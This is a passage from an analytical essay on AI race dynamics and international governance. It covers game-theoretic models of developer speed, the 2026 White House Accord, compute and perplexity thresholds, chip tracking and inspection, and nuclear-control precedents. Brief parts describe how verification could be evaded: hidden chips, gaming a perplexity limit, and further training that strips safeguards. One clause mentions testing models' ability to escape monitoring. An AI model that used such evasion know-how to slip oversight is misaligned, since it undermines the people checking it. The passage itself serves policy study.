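Another assumption in the table that favours mergers is that the total danger at a given pace is the same however many developers there are. If each project instead adds a fixed danger of its own, Gan's formula gives a hurdle of 7.5% for two developers, only slightly below the 8.3% for three. Merging three developers into two would then slow the remaining developers very little. The world would still be safer in the cases Gan calculated, but mostly because there would be one fewer project.

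### One rival outside the laboratory

If the United States and its allies merged all their developers into one laboratory, and one capable developer elsewhere stayed out, the situation would resemble the row for two developers, where the chance of catastrophe is 53%. The merger would achieve about a third of the reduction in risk that a common rule for everyone would.

The resemblance is loose, because Gan models equal companies in one country and leaves out foreign rivals. An outsider that was years behind would put less pressure on the laboratory than an equal would. But a rival state might care far more than a company does about coming first, so two states could race almost as fast as three companies. If the prize were worth so much that B was negligible by comparison, π would be close to 1 and the hurdle for two developers would be 8.0%, nearly as high as for three companies in the main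 case.

The paper's appendix gives a more hopeful result for two developers. When one developer slows down slightly from an equal position, its rivals also slow down if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2). With two developers, N(N − 2) is zero, so the condition always holds. The developer that has pulled ahead is already more likely to win, so another month of lead is worth less to it. If a laboratory went slowly, its one rival would therefore slow down somewhat too, though Gan does not calculate by how much.

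### An owner who will not wait

The 6% chance of catastrophe in the table depends on owners being willing to take 69 months over a takeoff they could finish in 18. If the common rule is allowed to delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the best possible result is a 30-month takeoff with a 47% chance of catastrophe, which is only a little better than two developers racing each other.

Impatience has the same effect as rivalry, because developers under a common rule slow down until V equals what they themselves lose by waiting. Gan's results for other hurdles therefore also describe a less patient sole owner. If the owner lost 0.75% of the value at stake with each month of delay, it would accept a 12% chance of catastrophe. At 2.75% a month it would accept 33%, and at 5% a month it would go as fast as two racing developers and accept 53%. A government that expected a war might discount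 the future by 5% a month, though no ordinary investor does.

The model also treats the joint owner as maximising only what the developers stand to gain, which leaves out customers who wait longer for better AI and people outside the companies whom a catastrophe would kill. Governments that cared about those deaths would probably go slower than Gan's owner, while governments that wanted new weapons might go faster. The model cannot be used to predict which kind of government would run the laboratory.

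### The same gain without a merger

Gan gets the 6% by applying a common speed limit to three companies that remain separate. If the limit binds all three, merging them adds nothing in this model. The case for a joint laboratory over a speed limit then has to depend on other factors, such as whether governments can enforce the limit.

Companies would have a selfish reason to want such a rule. If we put the table's numbers into Gan's payoff formula, each developer's expected payoff is more than three times as high under the common rule as in the race, because its business is much more likely to survive. But a mere promise would fail, because a company could gain by breaking it. If two companies kept to 0.06% and the third went back to 50%, the third would finish about four years before the others and almost certainly win the prize. By the same formula, its expected payoff would rise by about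 40%, even though this would raise the chance of catastrophe from 6% to about 40%.

A merger removes this temptation as long as no member leaves or runs a secret project, because members of one laboratory all finish at the same time.

Three separate companies could also remove much of the risk by agreeing to divide the prize equally, whoever finished first. Speed would no longer win any of them a larger share, and in Gan's model the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement from a common rule. At the lower danger level, the agreement would bring 69% of the improvement, leaving a risk of about 10% instead of the 3.8% under a common rule. The companies would still go too fast because each would count only a third of the danger it caused.

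The opposite experiment leaves the prize in place but has each company count all the danger from its own research, as a perfect liability law might. Risk then falls only to 33% in the main case. Competing for the prize and ignoring part of the danger each add much more risk when the other is present. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger will take large risks for a fairly small improvement in its odds of winning.

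This is encouraging for the parts of a joint project that divide money, but less so for the parts that concern power, because states can split revenue more easily than they can split a military advantage.

In Gan's model, complete openness would have the same effect as a common rule. If every developer published its findings about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and each developer's choices would speed up or slow down the whole field. In practice, developers would publish late and leave things out, which would bring back part of the race. Proposals like MAGIC would instead keep the research secret to prevent foreign rivals and others from misusing it, a risk the model does not include.

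### One careful developer, and the White House Accord

If only one of three developers adopts the slow pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Milder restraint by one developer also achieves a similarly small fraction of what a common limit would. If one developer cuts its share to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if the same limit applied to all three.

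Gan applies the model to an agreement from September 29, 2026. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that day. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it has four layers of controls for companies that train frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
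- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

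The accord doesn't limit how fast a company may develop AI, so in Gan's model every signatory still faces the racing hurdle. Audits might make companies spend more on safety. Gan tests a generous case in which every developer raises its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. Some of the benefit is lost because developers that feel safer race harder, putting all their remaining compute into capability research. With the same safety share under a common rule, the risk would be 4.1%.

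A 21-point reduction would still be a large achievement for a voluntary agreement. Gan may also underestimate the accord by assuming that audits have no direct effect on speed. If an auditor finds a serious fault and the board insists on repairing it before training continues, the company slows down. But each company decides for itself whether to wait, and it falls behind the others if it does.

### When developers pay for speed with safety

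Gan fixes the safety share in the main case, so a developer can't move compute from safety to speed. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), by contrast, each firm chooses how to divide limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it comes.

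They also find a critical number of firms below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. When there are more firms than that, AGI has a negative expected value for the firms themselves, but they still race. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

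The case for limiting compute therefore depends on how many firms are competing. In the model, extra resources always speed up AGI, but they make it more dangerous only when the number of firms is above the critical number. Below it, the danger falls because each firm can use some of the extra resources for safety. Dziuda suggests combining fewer competitors with more support for those that remain, and a joint laboratory with a large budget would fit that advice well.

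Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues disagree in part with Gan about what happens when one developer slows down alone. They find that if a firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and everybody may be better off. In Gan's main case, Π/B and N(N − 2) are both 3, so if one of three developers slows down a little, the others don't respond, and if it slows down a lot, they respond only partially, as described above. How competitors respond depends on the size of the prize compared with the rest of the business, which neither paper measures.

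They also think a cautious public developer could make private ones more careful. This partly answers the worry that, without a ban on outside development, the laboratory would just be one more competitor. In Gan's model, a fourth developer that raced like the others would raise the risk from 75% to 81%. A public laboratory could do better than this only if its rivals believed it would stay slow even while losing.

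### Whether rivals can hold each other back

Gan's developers choose a pace once and never react to one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a full pause to a maximum speed of 1. Safety research advances at a steady speed, g, that is less than 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when at least one firm has gone beyond the level that safety research has reached. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

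A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability advances and shrink at rate β as its rival's capability advances. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps racing. Whether the firms race depends on how the danger of racing compares with these two amounts.

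In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which puts the two cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.0. If the danger is below 0.5, both firms would rather race than keep pace with safety. If it is above 1.0, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even when its rival doesn't, so permanent racing is not stable. Between the cutoffs, both racing and restraint are stable.

At a danger of 0.9, two tied firms that keep pace with safety each get 0.40 for every unit of current profit, while two that race each get 0.345. But a firm with a small lead that slows down alone until its rival catches up gets only 0.340. Both firms would prefer restraint, but neither can bring it about by slowing down first. A merger would help most here, because a sole owner could choose the better outcome. Two separate firms could also reach it if each kept pace with safety and threatened to race forever once the other stopped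 doing so.

A merger would not help if the danger was below the lower cutoff, because a sole owner who counted only the firms' profits, and chose between the same two paths, would also race. A joint laboratory that inherited the companies' commercial goals could therefore do the same. The firms in the model lose only their profits in a disaster, so the danger could be far too high for the public and still too low to make the owner slow down.

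As in RAND's repeated game, the threat deters only cheating that the other side can see. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm sees its rival's models only when they go on sale, some time after the rival has built them. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before its rival reacts, and it keeps that lead afterwards. With the numbers above and a danger that stays at 0.9, their formula puts the value of cheating at 0.345 if the rival notices at once and up to 0.417 if the rival takes very long to notice. Restraint is worth 0.40, so the agreement survives a short delay but not a long one.

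One proposal is to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, such as staff from METR, a group that tests frontier AI, to report on models before release. A joint laboratory would go further by giving its members direct access to the same internal models. Neither arrangement would reveal what a developer that didn't take part was building.

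## What would be banned elsewhere, and how the ban would be checked

A ban on high-risk development outside the joint laboratory has to bind developers that would never invite an evaluator in. Developers must be able to tell whether a training run is legal before they start it, and outsiders need some way to notice violations. Basing the ban on compute meets both needs fairly well, because developers have to buy or rent chips before training, and very large collections of chips are hard to hide.

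### Where the proposals draw the line

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest two compute thresholds for MAGIC. National governments would audit and closely monitor any training run above a lower "Frontier Threshold". Training above a higher "Horizon Threshold" would be illegal outside the laboratory. In 2023 they suggested that cloud providers refuse runs of more than 10^24 FLOP.

The same number appears in the draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone. Their treaty has no joint laboratory. It would ban high-risk development everywhere, possibly for decades, and a globally monitored development project might be one of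 the conditions for lifting the ban. But its checks would work in much the same way if one site were exempt.

The philosopher William MacAskill sets the threshold a thousand times higher in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* (January 2026). Members of his project could train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP only if the project approved and they accepted oversight to verify that the model could not "meaningfully automate AI R&D", the research and engineering that produce better AI.

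| Size of training run | MAGIC | Scher and colleagues | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | legal | legal | legal |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | legal, with audits above the lower threshold | legal with approval and monitoring | legal |
| 10^24 to 10^27 | only in the laboratory | illegal | legal |
| Above 10^27 | only in the laboratory | illegal | only with approval and oversight |

Models that anyone can download already exceed the lower line. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. Companies rarely publish the figures for their best models, but *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. It attributes the disclosure to Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish.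 If that is right, MacAskill's line is at least ten times too high to affect most of them.

The two lines would also affect very different numbers of developers. Nvidia's H100, the chip that these proposals use as a unit, performs roughly 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training. If an hour on one costs $2, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1 million and a run of 10^27 about $1 billion. MacAskill argues that intense oversight is feasible because only a handful of companies could afford to cross his line. His argument doesn't apply at 10^24, because thousands of companies can spend a million dollars. A ban low enough to cover today's frontier models would therefore require monitoring far more developers than one that exempts them.

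### How a fixed threshold loses its grip

Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Suppose a model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, a hundred times the limit of 10^24. At that rate, a company could legally train an equally capable model after about four years and two months.

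The draft treaty's lower compute threshold would become less effective at the same rate. By then, a training run of 10^22 FLOP, which nobody monitors, would produce a model as capable as one that took 10^24 FLOP when the treaty was signed.

A newer estimate of the rate of progress is lower. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to a factor of about 44, or 1.9 per year. At that rate, the compute needed to train the model in the example would fall below the limit after a little over seven years instead of four.

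Patel and Han used at most 10^19 FLOP per model, and they think careful data selection may matter less for large models. Their experiment also excludes any methods that companies have kept secret. The true rate for frontier models could therefore be higher or lower, and progress may not be smooth. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar invention would immediately shorten the threshold's useful life by almost two years, perhaps without warning.

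MAGIC would lower the threshold as methods improve. Scher and colleagues think this would eventually mean policing ordinary computers, which they consider impractical and wrong, so they would restrict research instead. Their treaty would forbid work that makes general AI more capable or makes the ban harder to check, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Patel and Han's result makes that prohibition harder to draft, because if most of the savings come from collecting and filtering text, a ban on new algorithms wouldn't prevent most of them.

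Unlike a complete halt, an exclusive laboratory would let its scientists keep finding more efficient methods. Each method that leaked would make a banned system cheaper to build elsewhere.

### Training after the first run

Compute thresholds date from a time when models gained most of their ability in pretraining, where they learn to predict text. Companies now add a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever earned a good score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses an index combining many tests, finds that the best score rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had before. The change came around the time companies turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering.

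Further training of existing models makes it harder to count computation toward a legal limit. Suppose a company downloads DeepSeek-R1 and trains it further. If the law adds the new training to the old, the total exceeds the limit of 10^24 operations before the company starts, and even adapting the model to answer customers' questions would be illegal. If the count restarts at zero, the company can make the model much more capable without coming near the limit. Legislators could set a separate, lower limit for further training, but they would have to know how much capability a given amount of training can add, which also changes over time.

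A threshold on training compute doesn't count compute used at run time. A reasoning model often does better on a hard problem if it works for longer or makes many attempts, so the threshold can't show how capable a finished model will be when someone runs it on a lot of chips. Scher and colleagues want development to stop before anyone trains a model that could do catastrophic harm simply by running. Once such a model existed, they argue, governments would have to control the use of AI as well as its development, which would be much more invasive.

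### Banning only the most dangerous abilities

In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill proposes that the international project have a monopoly only on training runs that are both above the compute threshold and aimed at certain abilities. This would leave most large runs open to other developers. The main restricted ability is automating AI research or chip design, which he considers the most worrying because AI that improves AI could make progress extremely fast, leaving little time to deal with the other dangers. He also includes abilities that could lead to catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens.

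Governments would meanwhile pay for AI that helps people cope with rapid change. His examples include forecasting, policy analysis, and finding agreements that leave both sides better off. Governments could offer grants and prizes, or promise in advance to buy a system that reaches a certain standard.

A narrower ban, unlike a general one, could weaken the race by giving companies and countries outside the project less reason to build a rival. The companies could still do advanced work and sell it, and the countries would get many of the benefits. MacAskill also points out that some AI abilities, such as finding mutually beneficial treaties, are good for a country even when its adversaries have them.

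Inspectors would audit a model's abilities periodically during training, and some might work inside the company. MacAskill admits that nobody can say exactly which abilities count as automating research, but he compares this to fraud, which is illegal even though no law lists every form of it. The comparison works for a company that deliberately breaks the rule, but less well for one that improves a model's general programming skill, which is useful to nearly every customer and also speeds up AI research.

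A recent investigation shows how hard the measurement is. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. The team reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. But the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that the team had found most informative.

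A treaty inspector could have stronger rights of access than METR did, but a prosecutor could still do little with a range from almost no effect to nearly a threefold one. The finding also means that, if most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, AI that noticeably speeds up AI research already exists well below MacAskill's threshold, where his restriction does not apply. His project could lower the threshold, as the draft treaty text allows, but the restriction would then cover more companies, which would weaken his argument that there are few enough to supervise closely.

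MacAskill names another weakness himself, which is that someone might take a permitted model and train it further until it had a prohibited ability.

### OpenAI's perplexity yardstick

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that AI companies measure general ability more directly by comparing their models' perplexity (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.90 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 41%, and 0.69 means about 50%.

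Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models score about 0.68 to 0.70. He suggests that companies promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then called for such limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards required at each step.

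Unlike a compute threshold, this limit would not loosen as training became more efficient, because a model that reached 0.70 with a third of the compute would still score 0.70. The limit could also start to matter very soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's scores fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. Going from 0.90 to 0.70 would take nine years at the old rate and about 15 months at the new one.

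Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He calls the measure an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, because it leaves out reinforcement learning. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all score between 0.902 and 0.904 on the measure, but 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of them, scoring about 0.876 (lower is better), but gets only 137 on the index. A limit set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

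Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). According to Faisal, Kaplan would instead combine a score for finished models with tests of their ability to escape monitoring and an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results.

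Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes each token easier to predict and would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. Scoring models on an agreed set of texts, by character instead of by token, would remove much of this problem.

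Deliberate cheating is harder to rule out. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that can never write the letter Z. It gives every text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it passes any limit. Auditors would spot that trick, but a subtler one might look like an ordinary design choice. Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing pretrained models into AI researchers better than any human. They still support the limit as a first standard that companies could extend.

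Perplexity can't help inspectors find a secret model outside the laboratory, because they need access to a model to measure its perplexity. It could help the laboratory decide each year how low to set the compute threshold, but finding people who ignore the threshold would still require finding their chips.

### Following the chips

MAGIC would begin checking the ban through cloud providers. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that this needs no new domestic monitoring, because providers already track the size of training runs to bill customers and enforce their terms of service. This would cover developers who rent computing power, but not a company or an army with its own data centre, so members would also have to track chips.

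Scher and colleagues propose a system that starts at the factory. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips or the machines needed to produce them, so members could record each new chip before it reached a buyer. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025), or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. The table shows the main checks and what a violation would probably look like at each stage.

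| Stage | What the owner declares | What inspectors examine | A likely sign of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production | output and buyers | shipments and supply records | chips that leave the factory and never reach a registered site |
| Chips already sold | number and location | sales records, power use, tips and surprise visits | a large group of chips at an unregistered site |
| Data centres | what the chips are doing | whether they run existing models or train new ones | training on chips reserved for running models |
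| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | size and methods of the run | use of approved methods only | a larger run, or a technique that nobody was allowed to develop |

Sixteen H100s would take about two weeks to perform 10^22 operations and about four years to perform 10^24. The limit on small groups of chips would therefore make an illegal run very slow, though owners could do some unmonitored training above 10^22 operations.

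Telling training from ordinary use is technically harder than counting chips. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes one method. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and an inspector could later check that the recorded training produces the weights in the snapshots. Inspectors would need to check only a random sample of chips. If a tenth of the chips at a site were secretly used for a forbidden run, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time.

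Such software has to resist attempts to defeat it by owners who physically control the machine. Scher and colleagues eventually want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, but would begin with inspectors who have continuous physical access. The inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets from the companies and states they inspect. The United States and China would also be free to gather their own evidence, so neither would have to trust a common inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

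Research leaves fewer physical traces. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, few enough for governments to interview many of them and to reward whistleblowers. Relying on that scarcity was safer in 2025. If AI now does a growing share of AI research, a secret project needs fewer of those people, and inspectors cannot interview the AI systems that replace them as they would interview people.

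### How quickly inspectors would have to find a secret project

A thousand H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 23 days, and ten thousand could complete it in a little over two. Annual inspections would therefore be far too infrequent to interrupt a run already under way at an unregistered site, and even monthly inspections might come after it had finished.

Inspectors have more time if they notice the preparations. Collecting the chips, finding a building, installing power and cooling, and recruiting engineers can take months or years. Larger projects are easier to notice. A hundred thousand H100s need well over 100 megawatts with their cooling, as much as a small city, and a government that looked for such a site would probably find it. A thousand H100s need between one and two megawatts, which is ordinary for a commercial building. Power use alone would not expose the smaller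 project, so inspectors would have to rely on chip records or an informant.

The ban outside the laboratory is easiest to check for projects on the scale of today's largest data centres. A secret run near 10^24 FLOP would be much easier to miss, but with current methods it would produce a model well behind the frontier. Each year of progress would let developers train more capable systems in runs too small to detect reliably. This is the best argument for the research restrictions, even though they are intrusive.

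Scher and colleagues also discuss the risk that a country might openly quit the agreement and use its registered chips. It could start at once, because their treaty leaves data centres in place so that people can keep using existing AI. If members instead dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning to preserve the benefits of existing models, and rely on other members being willing to act quickly.

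### Chips that are already missing

Smugglers already have several years of practice evading American export controls. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. One per cent of that middle estimate, or 1,400 chips, could cross the 10^24 line in less than three weeks if gathered in one place.

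Smuggling chips might be harder under a worldwide ban. A dealer can now legally buy chips in one country and divert them to another. If every member registered its chips, unrecorded sales would be legal in fewer places, and a missing shipment would lead to an investigation. But the chips would also be worth more. A state that wanted a secret project could pay far above the market price, and customs officers who now look for breaches of American law might work for the government that ordered the chips.

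Chips sold before registration began are a larger problem. Scher and colleagues argue that new production will not soon make them irrelevant, because the danger depends on the number of hidden chips rather than their share of the world's total. If a country had a million AI chips and inspectors found 99% of them, which would be an impressive result for a new inspectorate, the remaining 10,000 would be enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP in just over three weeks.

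Voluntary registration would probably do worse. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other was hiding chips, even if both governments were honest. They propose that intelligence services compare sales records with reports from insiders and evidence from electricity use. A hidden stock becomes less useful over time as its chips break down and fall behind new ones. But if training efficiency keeps tripling every year, the stock could become more dangerous for as long as the chips last.

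### Stolen weights

A limit on training does not prevent the theft of model weights. This matters more when only one laboratory has the most advanced models, because a single theft would give the recipient a system that nobody outside the laboratory could legally build.

Chip controls still limit what a thief can do with a stolen model. A group with 16 H100s might run a few copies of a large model, but not the many thousands that a state would want for research or cyberattacks. It could also train the model further, and even a little training can sometimes remove safeguards. A government with a hidden data centre could do much more. Monitored sites offer some protection if inspectors can tell which models are running, but a check that only distinguishes training from use would not detect that a model in use was stolen.

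MacAskill proposes encrypting the project's weights and dividing them among its founding members, so that no country held a complete copy. The project would still have to combine the pieces to use the model, and its data centres would then need protection. A treaty could not secure models that companies have already released for download, such as DeepSeek-R1, because copies are on an unknown number of private computers and could not be recalled.

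### States that never sign

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. That delay would be valuable, but shorter than any of the proposals' supporters want.

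They expect nearly all other states to follow a coalition led by Washington and Beijing, partly because the coalition could offer security and continued access to permitted AI. States that refused could not legally buy advanced chips or the equipment to make them. This would seriously hinder most countries, since few could build a modern chip industry without foreign machines. It would matter less to a country that had already bought a large stock of chips.

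MacAskill starts with a different group: the United States, its closest intelligence allies and four countries essential to chip production. China would be invited, but the project could begin without it. Countries that trained models above 10^27 FLOP without permission, or attacked members' computer systems, would lose all AI-related trade. This would probably work against a small country. But China makes its own AI chips and has companies close behind the American frontier, so cutting it off might encourage the national project that the ban is supposed to prevent.

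Whether China joins the coalition therefore makes a large difference to export controls. If it joins, the controls would mostly have to restrain weaker states rather than the laboratory's most capable rival.

### Whether the penalties would deter

MacAskill proposes barring companies that cheat from training further models, and possibly imprisoning the people responsible. He thinks the temptation to cheat would be weak, because employees might report it and companies could still make large profits from AI that does not automate research. The second reason looks doubtful now. If AI assistance has roughly doubled the pace of progress at one of the leading companies, giving it up would slow a company considerably, and one that secretly kept it could pull ahead of everyone who complied. Prison is still a strong threat to executives and engineers with other well-paid options, provided their own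 government wants to catch them.

States are much harder to threaten. The draft treaty begins with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. If these measures failed, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the development of superintelligence, which could cover sabotage or a military attack. Scher and colleagues point to past interventions against countries that broke arms agreements.

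RAND's game gives a rough idea of how large a penalty would have to be. In the version with a cost of 10, a country that accelerated alone improved its expected payoff from 60 to 74. If it had an even chance of being caught, a penalty of more than 28 would make cheating unattractive. If its leaders instead valued coming second at −100, because they feared that the winner would dominate them, cheating would improve their expected payoff by 50. The penalty would then have to exceed 100, the value of winning. Economic sanctions might well be a large enough penalty in the first case, but it is hard to imagine that they would be in the second.

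A better chance of detection would reduce the penalty needed, but only if detection came early, because a state that already had superintelligence might have little to fear from sanctions. The threat of force would also be weak against a nuclear power, which would know that members would hesitate to attack its data centres. The penalties are therefore most convincing against companies and smaller states. The United States and China would each hold back mainly because they knew the other could discover a secret project in time to restart its own. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders who suspected such a project might abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

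## The nuclear precedents: international ownership in 1946 and IAEA inspection

The closest precedent for an exclusive AI laboratory is a plan to control atomic energy, drawn up in early 1946 when governments faced similar mutual suspicion. Only the United States had atomic bombs, and American officials expected to lose that monopoly within five to twenty years. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how states could control the technology together. David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, chaired the group, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer guided its technical thinking. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), written in seven weeks and usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed that an international body own and run every dangerous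 part of the atomic industry.

### Why the consultants preferred ownership to inspection

Under the plan, only a United Nations body called the Atomic Development Authority could mine or refine uranium, enrich it, run the reactors that make plutonium, or study atomic explosives. States and companies could still use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors, and eventually build power stations with fuel leased from the Authority.

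The consultants had first tried to design an inspection system for a treaty that banned only bombs. They gave up because the same mines and reactors serve peaceful and military purposes, so inspectors would have to work out what each owner meant to do with the product. One large enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Each country would still fear that its rivals were cheating, which would give it a reason to start its own secret programme.

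International ownership reduces what inspectors have to prove. Barnard and colleagues wrote that "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is a breach from the day it opens, and inspectors don't have to find out where the ore is going.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that a pure police force would attract poor staff and soon fall behind the science. Inspectors cannot look for a kind of factory they do not know exists. An Authority that did its own research would know what a secret project might look like, and its engineers could learn a lot about national programmes while helping to run them.

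Much of this applies to AI. If only the joint laboratory may train models above the compute threshold, inspectors who find a larger training run elsewhere need not ask what the model is for. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) also concludes that an international monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than other restrictions, though it might erode national sovereignty. The point about expertise applies too, since the laboratory's staff would work at the frontier and know how little compute it now takes to train a dangerous model.

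The danger signal was clearer for uranium, however, because uranium had few commercial uses in 1946 and a mine would stand out, whereas most of the work in a data centre would stay legal. An unregistered site full of advanced chips would resemble an illegal mine, but a registered site could secretly train a forbidden model, and the consultants wanted to avoid this problem of lawful plants doing unlawful work. To follow their plan closely, the laboratory would have to own all the advanced chips and lease computing power to everyone else. MAGIC instead leaves the chips with the cloud providers.

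The consultants did not rely on joint ownership to end all rivalry, so they wanted the Authority's plants and stockpiles spread among several countries. If one government seized those on its territory, others would have similar ones on theirs. This arrangement works if the others have time to respond. The American negotiator later estimated that a country could make a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. A government that seized a data centre with usable model weights inside could start running the system almost at once.

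The plan also rested on technical judgements, at least one of which was wrong. The consultants believed that the Authority could "denature" fuel so that using it in a bomb would take a major industrial effort. Zaidi and Dafoe note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that this was not technically possible. The other main judgement, that nobody could make a bomb without uranium, has held up much better. Even hydrogen bombs need a fission explosion to set them off. A compute threshold rests on a similar assumption, that nobody can develop high-risk AI without a large training run. That assumption will probably not hold for as long, because training keeps getting cheaper.

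### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to negotiate at the United Nations. Baruch presented the American proposal on June 14, 1946.

Accounts differ on how much Baruch changed the consultants' plan. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes one major change, to enforcement. The consultants had left out penalties to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and wanted no country to be able to veto it. Zaidi and Dafoe add that he gave private industry a larger role in mining and refining and insisted on a survey of Soviet resources as a first step.

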